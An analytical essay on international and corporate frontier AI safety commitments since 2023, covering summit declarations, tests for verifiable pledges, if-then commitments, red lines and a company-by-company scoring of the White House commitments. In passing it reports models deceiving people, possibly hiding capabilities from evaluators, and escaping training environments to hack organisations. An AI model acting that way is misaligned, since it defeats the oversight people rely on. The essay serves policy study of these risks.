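# Concrete commitments on frontier AI safety after the summit pledges

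## The summit pledges and what makes a commitment concrete

Frontier AI safety commitments are promises that governments and AI companies have made since 2023 about how companies will build, test and release the most capable AI systems. Many came out of a series of international summits. Some are declarations of shared concern that governments sign, and others are lists of practices that companies agree to follow. Few are legally binding.

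Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability for their time. A model that was at the frontier in 2023 is now far behind it. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes two ways such a model could do severe harm. People could misuse it, with cybersecurity and biotechnology the areas of greatest concern, or its developers could lose control of it because it does something they didn't intend.

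Ministers who met in Seoul six months later were more specific, in a statement that the Australian Department of Industry reproduces in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They had in mind a model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in getting chemical or biological weapons, and a model that escapes human oversight by deceiving people, by copying itself without permission or by getting round its safeguards. (A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or monitoring how people use it.)

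### Four summits

The British government held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a political declaration without legal force, and New Zealand joined a year later. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) calls it the first major international declaration on AI safety that both the United States and China signed. The list of signatories is the list of countries represented, and Russia is not on it.

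In Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration with an annex on safety research. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU then signed a longer statement, in which they planned to identify thresholds, meaning stated levels of capability or risk at which somebody must act. China took part in the talks but is not among the signatories listed in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

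France hosted the third summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 and renamed it the AI Action Summit. The summit produced a statement on AI for the public interest and sustainable development, and the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. The British complained that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and too little on national security, while the American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who reported both positions in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, called the leaked draft of the statement "bereft of firm commitments". The signatories only noted the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul.

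The New Delhi summit in February 2026 drew by far the most endorsers. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers of the declaration, including the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia. The declaration describes its guidelines and principles as "voluntary and non-binding" and does not contain the word "safety". The day before its release, the White House official Michael Kratsios told the summit "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Perrigo, 2026, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*). Thirteen companies also signed two separate pledges, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, on measuring how people use AI and on testing it in more languages.

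*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) counts the references to AI safety in the four summit declarations and finds 15 at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in New Delhi. Over the same period the list of signatories more than tripled. The evidence is mixed on whether governments gave up content to gain signatures. The Seoul ministers wrote the most specific of these texts, and China did not sign it, while nearly everyone signed the New Delhi text, which commits no one to anything on severe risks. But the Paris statement was also thin, and two of the most important countries did not sign it. Other things had changed too, including the administration in Washington, and India, the first host from the Global South, wanted to talk about access to AI and its uses in development.

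The next summit is due in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to SWI swissinfo.ch's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). In *Parldigi direkt* (2026), Gerhard Andrey, a member of the Swiss parliament, warned that it must not end with just a nice group photo.

### Why nobody could break the Bletchley Declaration

The central promise of the Bletchley Declaration is that its signatories will strengthen their cooperation to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the specific risks of frontier AI.

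To show a year later that one of the 28 countries had broken this promise, a critic would first have to show that action had been appropriate. The declaration sets no standard for that, and each government judges for itself, so a government that did nothing can reply that nothing was called for. The critic could instead cite the words "identify" and "understand", but a single seminar would satisfy both. The declaration also sets no deadline for acting and names no body to hear complaints. It uses the word "appropriate" nine times, in most cases similarly leaving the decision to each government.

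The governments that signed the declaration affirmed that developers of frontier AI have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, which they should meet through testing, evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves) and "other appropriate measures". But companies did not sign the declaration, and the governments did not undertake to enforce this responsibility. A smaller group at Bletchley made a separate promise about testing models before release.

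The declaration still achieved its aim of getting rival governments to agree publicly that the risks exist. There is also a reasonable case for voluntary commitments in general. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, argues that they are flexible, encourage companies to be open about how they reduce risk, and can set a baseline for consensus, though they do not replace regulation. Just after Bletchley, Ó hÉigeartaigh took a firmer position in the University of Cambridge's *The AI Summit was a promising start*, arguing that with technology this powerful "we cannot rely on voluntary self-regulation" and that regulators need the power to monitor and intervene at each stage of development. Both treat voluntary commitments as a beginning, but they disagree about how far to rely on them in the meantime. Nobody can settle that disagreement when a promise is too vague for anyone to tell whether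 it has been kept.

### Five tests

Five questions test whether a promise could be broken. They work equally well on declarations, company policies, statutes and recent texts such as the Paris Call of November 2026.

1. Whom does the promise bind? It should name a company or a government, or define a class so clearly that each member knows it belongs.
2. To what act? "Publish", "test" and "withhold" are acts. "Promote", "strengthen" and "take seriously" are attitudes, or at best directions.
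3. By what date, or on what trigger? A trigger is an event that starts the duty, such as the end of a training run.
4. Who checks, and with what evidence? The promisor's own word is the weakest answer.
5. What follows a breach? It may be a fine, the loss of a contract, a forced withdrawal of the product, or nothing.

The Seoul ministers' plan for thresholds comes close to being a concrete commitment. It has named parties, an act (developing proposals for thresholds) and a date (the Paris summit). But the drafters qualified the act with the phrase "with the ambition of", so no minister broke a promise when the Paris statement contained no thresholds.

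The New Delhi company pledge on usage data is more concrete. According to *The Big Picture* (2026), by the consultancy The Asia Group, the companies promised that by the next AI summit they would publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems. The pledge gives thirteen named companies a deadline of June 2027, and anyone can check whether they have published, although a short blog post with one chart would arguably count. The companies are to report progress through channels such as the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative in which developers describe their own practices. A company that publishes nothing faces no penalty. The companion pledge, to strengthen evaluations across languages and cultures, sets no baseline for measuring improvement.

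So the most checkable promise from New Delhi is about economic statistics. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, complained in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) that delegates had discussed loss of control, national security and child safety in the corridors with more urgency than ever, but that none of this reached the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more generous. He said that any commitments at all were a good sign and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. The five tests cannot show which reaction is right, because they measure how firm a promise is, not whether it is about the right thing.

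A commitment is binding if breaking it has a legal consequence, and verifiable if it is specific enough that an outsider with the right access can tell whether it was kept. People often use the two words interchangeably.

A promise can be verifiable without being legally binding. In Seoul, sixteen companies agreed that any of them that had not yet published a safety framework would do so before the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. These frameworks state which severe risks a company tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. When the summit opened, anyone could check online whether a company had kept its promise, but breaking it was not illegal.

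A commitment can also be legally binding but vague. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004 and reaffirmed by the Seoul ministers, binds every UN member and is meant to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of non-state actors. It requires each state to maintain "appropriate effective" physical protection for related materials, but sets no standard for judging what is appropriate or effective. Even an inspector with access to every laboratory in a country could be unable to say whether that country had complied. Similarly, a legislature that copied the Bletchley wording into a statute would create a binding duty that few courts could apply.

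### Rewriting a vague pledge

Take a sentence of the usual type:

> Developers will test their models as appropriate before release.

It fails all five tests. An imaginary company, X, could repair it one clause at a time, and at each step X would lose some freedom that the vague version had left it. The numbers below are only illustrations. The first repair says who must test, and which models:

> Company X will test every general-purpose model that it, or any firm it controls, trains with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

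X knows this figure from its own computing records, so there is little to dispute, but X can no longer exempt a model it considers harmless. The threshold is also crude, because developers need less computation to reach the same capability as training methods improve. Eventually a dangerous model will fall below the threshold, while a larger but less capable one will have to go through the whole procedure.

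"Test" is still empty. A company could ask its model three questions and call that a test.

> The tests are the evaluations listed in Annex A. They measure how much the model can help a person without expert training make a biological or chemical weapon or break into protected computer networks, and whether the model evades human oversight. X will run them both with and without the model's safeguards.

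Here X gives up its choice of method, which companies are reluctant to give up. According to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), the New Delhi pledges expressly preserve "flexibility in choice of tools and evaluation methodologies". Companies want this flexibility for reasons beyond convenience, because tests quickly become outdated as models improve and a fixed public list tempts a developer to train its model to pass. X could let an outside body revise Annex A twice a year, but then it would be promising to run tests it has never seen.

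The third clause deals with time:

> X will finish the tests at least 30 days before anyone outside the team that trained the model uses it. X will repeat the tests within 14 days of any incident report about the model.

An incident report is a notice to an authority that a model caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. Pre-deployment testing ordinarily means evaluating a model before customers or the public get it. The wording here also covers internal deployment, a company's use of a model in its own work, where "before release" would have left a gap of weeks or months. In return, X gives up control of its schedule. A rival that signed nothing can launch during those 30 days, and X's own engineers have to wait for a tool that their competitors may already have.

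So far everyone must take X's word for all of it.

> X will give its home country's government testing institute, or an independent evaluator that the institute approves, the full results, the records of each test and enough access to rerun any test. Before the 30 days end, that body will publish a statement on whether X ran every test in Annex A.

A government testing institute is a public body that evaluates frontier models, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An independent evaluator is a person or organisation outside the company that does similar work or checks the company's safety claims. The testers can work through X's own servers, so X need not hand over the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. This matters because anyone who copies the weights has the model. X does give up secrecy, because outsiders will see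 the model's weaknesses before its customers do, and some of the records may contain dangerous instructions. If the institute is short of staff, X's product will also have to wait to be tested.

The last clause supplies a consequence:

> If X lets anyone outside the training team use the model before that statement appears, or after a statement that X left out a test, it will withdraw the model within 72 hours and pay the state 1 percent of its annual revenue. X makes this pledge as a contract with its home country's government.

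The final sentence makes the pledge binding as well as verifiable, so X can no longer apologise for a breach and carry on. X also loses room for judgement in an emergency, such as when it wants to release a new model quickly because the old one has a serious security flaw. The clause would also lead X's lawyers to fight over every line of Annex A, and some companies that would happily have signed the original sentence would sign nothing.

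The finished pledge passes all five tests, but X could still run every evaluation, get alarming results, hand them to the institute and release the model on the thirty-first day, because it hasn't promised to act on what it finds. To make that promise, X would have to name a threshold in advance and say what it will do if a model crosses it, which might mean keeping a finished and very expensive product off the market.

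## What experts have asked companies and governments to promise

Company X's pledge still lacked a promise to act on the test results. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) asked companies for that promise and governments for much more. *Science* published the paper on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit opened. Three of its 25 authors, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Several of the 25 work in China. Another author, Philip Torr, said in the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* that it was time "to go from vague proposals to concrete commitments".

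### Budgets, access and liability

The paper's simplest demand is that large technology companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concerned safety. Checking whether a company has met the one-third target requires deciding what counts as safety research. The paper includes work on robustness, meaning that a model behaves predictably in unfamiliar situations, and any company that wants to sell a reliable product already does some of that. A developer could therefore get closer to one third by relabelling existing projects. The paper proposes no accounting rule to prevent this and sets no date for meeting the target.

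Most of the experts' other demands are for governments, starting with far more money for oversight bodies. The University of Oxford pointed out that the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, had $10 million a year, while the Food and Drug Administration had $6.7 billion. The experts also want regulators to protect whistleblowers, monitor how companies use supercomputers, and make developers register frontier models and report incidents.

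Under this plan, auditors would work on site from the start of a model's development. They would have "white-box" access, which lets them examine the model's inner workings, and permission to fine-tune it, which means training it a little further. Fine-tuning matters because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and someone who stole the weights could train those refusals away. An auditor who can only type questions may learn how well the model refuses but little about what it could do without the refusals.

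Bengio and colleagues would hold developers legally accountable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. This includes foreseeable harms from releasing a model whose behaviour the developer cannot predict, so a company could not excuse itself by saying it had not expected the model's behaviour. They also want governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, restrict what those systems may do on their own, require security that can keep out state-level hackers, and halt development.

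People disagree about how soon such systems will arrive, so one proposal is to have strict rules take effect automatically when models reach certain capabilities. Anyone who expects slow progress should then expect the rules to impose little burden.

### An if-then commitment in full

To cover the time before such rules exist, the authors asked companies for "if-then" commitments: if a model turns out to have a specific dangerous capability, the company will take specific safety measures. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, takes one example apart in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Condensed and rewritten as a company's pledge, it runs:

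> If our model's advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, we will offer the model only in settings where determined users reliably fail to get that advice. We will keep its weights only where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them. Until we can do both, we will not deploy or store the model.

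Karnofsky calls the capability in the first sentence a tripwire and gives rough numbers to define it. The malicious person probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A substantial chance might mean anything above 10 percent. The ban on storage is severe, because a company that spent heavily to train such a model before its security was ready would have to delete it. In practice, the company would have to pause development once it saw warning signs.

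It is hard to tell whether a model has reached the tripwire. In the ideal experiment, novices with basic equipment and access to the model would try to make the weapon, and researchers would compare their results with those of a group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment. Researchers could instead set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty using a pathogen that does not spread between people, though this is slow and expensive. Or a human expert could play the part of a future model and advise novices by chat. Researchers would then check whether real models answer the same questions as well as the expert did.

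In 2024 most evaluators used much easier tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on those is probably far from the tripwire. One that does well may or may not be near it, so the easier tests stop being reassuring once models are capable enough to worry about. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer by starting the safety measures when tests show that a model is close to the tripwire.

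The pledge is clear about what a company must do and when, but not about who checks compliance or what happens after a breach. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities, and thought the framework would eventually need outside auditors and regulation. He also allows a company to stop complying if a developer that ignores the commitments is close to building a more capable model. This exception is understandable, since holding back alone may just give the lead to someone less careful. In a tight race, though, some rival will nearly always be close, and under a voluntary pledge the company itself decides when the exception applies.

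*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that companies should pause now, as if they had promised in 2020 to do so when a model crossed certain tripwires. Someone writing those tripwires might have included any model that seemed to deceive people or feign good behaviour, and models have since done these things, or nearly. The example may equally show that tripwires are hard to write years ahead, because a model can deceive people crudely long before it can do much damage that way. Karnofsky warned that the commitments of 2024 could also look ill-conceived after a year or two.

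### Safety cases

Under an if-then commitment, a company may go ahead until a test gives it a reason to stop. Bengio and colleagues consider that too lax for the most powerful models. Tests can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a model may show it only in a slightly different setting, and future models may behave differently during evaluation. Bengio and colleagues want developers to carry the burden of proof and make a safety case, a structured written argument that a system is safe enough. Companies already write safety cases in aviation, medical devices and defence software.

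The developer lists the ways the model could do serious harm, describes what prevents each one, and supports every claim with evidence that a critic could try to refute. For a weak model the argument can be short, since it may be enough to show that even skilled testers cannot get the model to do anything dangerous. For a stronger model the developer has to show that the safeguards work, perhaps by paying outsiders to attack them. Both arguments are less convincing if the model might be hiding what it can do. The government's part is to set the acceptable level of risk, have experts examine the developer's argument, and hold the developer liable if its claims later prove false.

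Western and Chinese scientists who met in Venice in September 2024 proposed something stricter. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), they describe a safety case as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. They suggest that once a model passes an early-warning threshold, states could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trains the model further or deploys it.

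The same scientists wrote that the science needed to control such advanced systems does not exist yet. Together, these positions come close to a ban on the most capable models until that science exists, and some of the signatories may have intended that. The effect depends largely on how sure the reviewers must be. Karnofsky thinks it will probably never be possible to rule out completely that a model has a tripwire capability, so a regulator who insisted on certainty would not approve any model.

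### Red lines

The Venice meeting belonged to the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which Bengio, Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin started in October 2023. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five meetings so far. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the participants drew up IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), under which no AI system should:

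- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could cross the other lines

Some of these would work much better as commitments than others. The word "unduly" would cause the same arguments as "appropriate" did in the Bletchley Declaration. The line on self-improvement has a large exception for anything a company approves, which includes telling its models to help build their successors. The line on cyberattacks is more precise, although "serious" would have to be defined with a number.

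The Beijing group also proposed a way to enforce the red lines. Governments would register large training runs, and a country's access to global markets would depend on an international audit of its AI rules, so a government that let its developers cross a red line would risk its trade.

In September 2025 two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Chinese developer Z.ai has also signed. The signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers suggest a treaty, national laws with licences and penalties, and an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

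The Global Call deliberately endorses no particular red line. It offers examples, such as keeping nuclear launch decisions away from AI and banning systems that people could not shut down immediately after losing control of them, but leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. That probably helped it gain signatures. It does set a deadline, which the Beijing scientists did not do when they proposed their specific lines. But the deadline is less firm than it looks, because the next steps that the organisers propose for the end of 2026 include a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations and a ministerial statement launching them, and either would fall well short of an agreement.

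### The means to slow down

If one company stops at a tripwire, its rivals can carry on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma because every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each loses by slowing down alone.

Employees of the frontier companies addressed this problem on 28 July 2026 in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), where they asked the US for a way to pace AI (Stan, 2026). The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day (Stan, 2026) and 1,386 by November (Pielemeier, 2026). They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). The signatories worry that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that models could then improve faster than people can understand or control them.

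The signatories asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" that would let the world control the pace of automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They named none of these tools, though earlier proposals suggest what some of them might be. To slow every developer at once, governments would first have to know who is training large models, which is the purpose of registering training runs and monitoring supercomputers. Each country would also want proof that the others had slowed down. The Venice group proposed research on tools for this kind of check: independent audits, software that records what a developer has done, and mechanisms built into AI chips. Someone would still have to decide when to slow down, by how much, and when to speed up again.

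The letter is weak as a commitment because it is a request to one government to "support" something, with no deadline, and neither the signatories nor their employers promised anything. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote in a comment on the letter that he would like the labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

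In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), US congressman Josh Gottheimer backed the letter but went further, calling for mandatory rules because OpenAI and Anthropic models had recently escaped their training environments and hacked real organisations. The hacks come at least close to the Beijing line on cyberattacks, though Gottheimer mentioned no financial losses. According to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, Amodei was urging companies to slow down by mid-September, and other major developers supported him.

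### Moratorium, rights and resilience

Some groups think preparing to slow down is not enough. On 29 September 2026, more than 60 civil society organisations and individual experts demanded an immediate worldwide halt to the development, deployment and sale of frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). They also called on investors to stop financing it. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reproduces their conditions for lifting the halt. Independent assessors would have to certify models before release. Companies would have to disclose safety spending, failed tests and serious incidents, and prevent harm to human rights and the environment, with executives criminally liable. Governments would ban capabilities that nobody can reliably control and strictly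 limit AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

The moratorium's supporters want much of what Bengio and colleagues want. The main disagreement is that Bengio and colleagues would let development continue while governments prepare to stop it, whereas the moratorium's supporters would stop it until the rules exist. Bengio and colleagues define frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models with the potential to cause severe or widespread harm, and any developer could argue that its own model doesn't qualify, but a moratorium needs a threshold too. Connor Leahy, an AI executive, made a narrower request in testimony to Canadian MPs, published on openparliament.ca. He asked them to "fully arrest" the development of superintelligent AI.

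Other campaigners care more about harm that AI is already doing. In *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), Evan Greer, director of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group known for campaigning against AI in surveillance and warfare, argues that nobody should trust the industry to regulate itself, and that companies should answer for past harm as well as prevent future harm. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that a US coalition ranging from Steve Bannon to labour unions and faith groups agreed on 34 principles, including keeping humans in charge and holding companies accountable.

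In October 2026, 84 academics, organisations and technical experts, most of them from the Global South, signed an open letter called *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance*. They object that the race between companies and countries deepens existing inequalities and moves too fast for regulators to keep up. Pielemeier, whose organisation co-leads the project behind the letter, compared it with *Pacing the Frontier* and two letters on independent evaluation, and found relatively few signatories in common. Bengio and colleagues argue that present and future risks often have similar solutions. This holds for incident reports, which are useful whether the incident is a fraud or an attempted weapon, but less so for thresholds for biological weapons, which don't help someone who has lost a job or a loan because of a faulty system.

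Researchers who emphasise resilience doubt that controls on models can work for long. Each capability gets cheaper to produce over time, as Karnofsky also expects, so it spreads to developers who have promised nothing. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2025), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues therefore want society to prepare for harmful uses of AI as well as try to prevent them. For instance, restrictions on DNA synthesis might stop an attacker who had excellent advice from a model. The scientists at the 2026 IDAIS meeting in London moved partly towards this view. Tsinghua University reports that they expected people with minimal technical skill to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and that their priorities included protecting critical infrastructure as well as strengthening safeguards on models.

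Bengio and colleagues support research on such defences but don't think they will be enough. More capable systems will eventually get round defences that humans build, and defences that rely on powerful AI only work if people can trust that AI. Resilience therefore seems most useful against misuse of models that are already widespread, and least useful against loss of control over a new model.

### Who supports which demand

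Bengio and colleagues made all eight demands in the table. Other groups supported some of them, often in a stronger or weaker form.

| Demand | What would happen | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Developers or outsiders test models for dangerous capabilities before release | Bengio and colleagues; Karnofsky for the Carnegie Endowment; IDAIS (Venice); Media Rights Agenda and its co-signatories |
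| Thresholds | Stricter duties begin at a stated level of capability or risk | Bengio and colleagues; Karnofsky for the Carnegie Endowment; IDAIS (Venice); *Global Call for AI Red Lines* |
| Security | Developers protect model weights from theft | Bengio and colleagues (against state-level hackers); Karnofsky for the Carnegie Endowment (against terrorists, in his example) |
| Incident reports | Developers disclose serious incidents | Bengio and colleagues; IDAIS (Venice); Media Rights Agenda and its co-signatories |
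| Audits | Outsiders with enough access check developers' claims | Bengio and colleagues; Karnofsky for the Carnegie Endowment; IDAIS (Venice); organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* |
| Whistleblower protection | The law protects employees who report dangers | Bengio and colleagues |
| Liability | Developers answer in law for harm | Bengio and colleagues; Media Rights Agenda and its co-signatories (including criminal liability for executives) |
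| Ability to pause | Companies or governments can stop or slow development | Bengio and colleagues (governments); Karnofsky for the Carnegie Endowment (each company); *Pacing the Frontier* (an international effort); Media Rights Agenda and its co-signatories (an immediate halt) |

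## The 2023 White House commitments, scored company by company

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including some of the measures that Bengio and colleagues demanded in *Science* ten months later. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). In July 2024, the White House announced that Apple had signed, the last company to do so (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

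The original text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

| What the companies promised | What the wording left open |
|---|---|
| Attack their own models to find dangers, with help from outside experts (red-teaming) | How much testing is enough, and what to do if it finds a danger |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | Companies need only "work toward" this |
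| Protect unreleased model weights | What counts as an "appropriately secure environment" |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws in their models | Which flaws qualify, and for how much |
| Help users tell whether audio or images are AI-generated | The duty covers only systems introduced after the company has developed a watermark, and there is no deadline for developing one |
| Publish reports on the abilities, limits and safety tests of significant new models | Which models are significant, and which results are too dangerous to publish |
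| Prioritise research on risks to society | Companies "commit generally" to aims such as protecting children |
| Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change | Almost any support for such work would do |

The model-specific commitments in the July text covered only models more powerful than the "current industry frontier", and the text gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. If "current" meant July 2023, the commitments covered every leading model released since. But if the frontier was meant to move, they did not cover a company's new model when a competitor's was more powerful. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version for the September signatories, covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. That wording was better suited to companies behind the frontier, but under it red-teamers would consider the listed risks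 only "where relevant", which left each company to decide what was relevant.

The commitments do well on the first of the five tests, since each company signed by name, and fairly well on the second, since red-teaming and publishing are actions. They set no deadlines, assigned nobody to check compliance, and stated no consequence for a breach. The White House called them only a first step towards binding obligations. Paul Scharre of the think tank Center for a New American Security took the same view in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (CNAS, 2023). The companies meant to keep their promises until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, but the text does not say who decides when that has happened.

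### Thirty yes-or-no questions

Two years after the first signing, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies on 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase in the eight commitments. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four questions about whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. These questions were still vague, so the researchers wrote criteria for each. Only Google and Inflection passed the first, which required a company to name a trust and safety team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

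The researchers accepted only evidence that a company had itself published by 31 December 2024, such as technical reports, blog posts and product policies. They ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis so that each company controlled its own score. For questions about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, which was o1 for OpenAI and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Anthropic.

Two of the researchers separately answered all 480 questions (30 for each company) and then settled their disagreements with the rest of the team. They initially agreed on 75.6 percent of the answers, a modest figure given that two people tossing coins would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments. If so, the companies could easily have disagreed in good faith about what they had signed.

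### The scores

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3 percent). The average was 53.3 percent. Apple scored lowest, with 13.3 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Company | Signed | All commitments | Weight security |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% | 67% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% | 67% |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% | 33% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% | 67% |
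| Amazon | July 2023 | 67% | 33% |
| Meta | July 2023 | 67% | 0% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53% | 0% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | 50% | 0% |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | 50% | 0% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% | 0% |
| Palantir | September 2023 | 37% or 47% | 0% or 100% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | 37% or 40% | 0% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | 37% | 0% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% | 0% |
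| Stability AI | September 2023 | 37% | 0% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13% | 0% |

(Wang and colleagues give two different totals for Palantir and for Scale AI.)

The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety. They averaged 74.4 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7 percent. Forum membership itself earned a company two of the points for sharing information, but this explains less than 7 percentage points of the 34-point gap. The first seven signatories also did better than the eight that followed, but this mostly reflects the same gap, because six of the seven were Forum members. The seventh, Inflection, scored no better than Adobe.

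Some points were easy to get. All sixteen companies passed the question about joining a forum on safety standards, because all belonged to a consortium set up by the US government. Watermarking had the highest average of any commitment, 92.2 percent, but half the companies received full marks by default because they had no flagship model that produced audio or images. The other half averaged about 84 percent. But no company passed the question about helping citizens understand AI.

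### One commitment, from wording to score

Protecting model weights was the weakest area. Under the third commitment, companies agreed to treat the weights of unreleased models as core intellectual property, and the text mentions three measures. Wang and colleagues turned each into a question:

1. Does the company keep its weights in a secure environment? General cloud security did not count.
2. Does it have a programme for detecting insider threats, meaning employees who might steal or leak the weights? The programme had to cover its models or AI services.
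3. Does it limit access to the weights to people who need it for their jobs? Limits on access to data or code did not count.

OpenAI passed the first question because it described research environments designed to protect weights, and the third because it built an internal service, AccessManager, to control who can reach sensitive resources, including weights. The researchers found no evidence of an insider threat programme, so OpenAI scored two out of three, or 67 percent.

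Anthropic also scored two, but for a different pair of measures. Its published safety policy mentioned an insider risk programme, but its description of access controls did not specifically cover weights. Microsoft scored two as well, and Amazon and Google scored one each. Meta scored zero, as did most of the others, because it had said it intended to detect insider threats but had given no evidence of doing so.

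Those points total 8 out of a possible 48, or 17 percent, the average Wang and colleagues report in their summary. Their detailed results give 22.9 percent. The difference matches the three points the scorers gave Palantir by default because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models. Elsewhere they count Palantir among eleven companies with zero. Leaving Palantir out would make more sense, and gives 18 percent. Weight security has the lowest average whichever of these figures is used.

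The scorers also had to make fine distinctions. Cohere got no point for stating that it limited access to its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools to employees who needed it, because this did not specifically cover model weights. Google got a point for limiting access to staff with a business need, although the printed justification does not mention weights either.

### Undisclosed or undone

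A zero in this study means the researchers did not find enough public evidence. IBM sells security services, including tools related to all three of these measures, but got zero because it had not clearly stated that it used them on its own Granite models. IBM probably does protect its own models, but nobody outside the company could tell from what it had published.

Companies have a good reason to keep some of this secret, because a detailed account of how they guard their weights would help a thief. They also had not promised to publish it. Wang and colleagues accept both points but argue that at least one company had disclosed something about each of the three measures, so the others could probably say more without harm. This seems right for the simplest facts. A company can confirm that it has an insider threat programme without explaining how it works, and it could show the details to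 an independent evaluator in confidence.

The scores on weights are therefore good evidence of how little companies had told the public, but they don't reliably show whose weights were safest. Even a full score would not have shown that a company could keep out the state-level hackers who worry Bengio and colleagues, because none of the three questions covers how strong the protection is.

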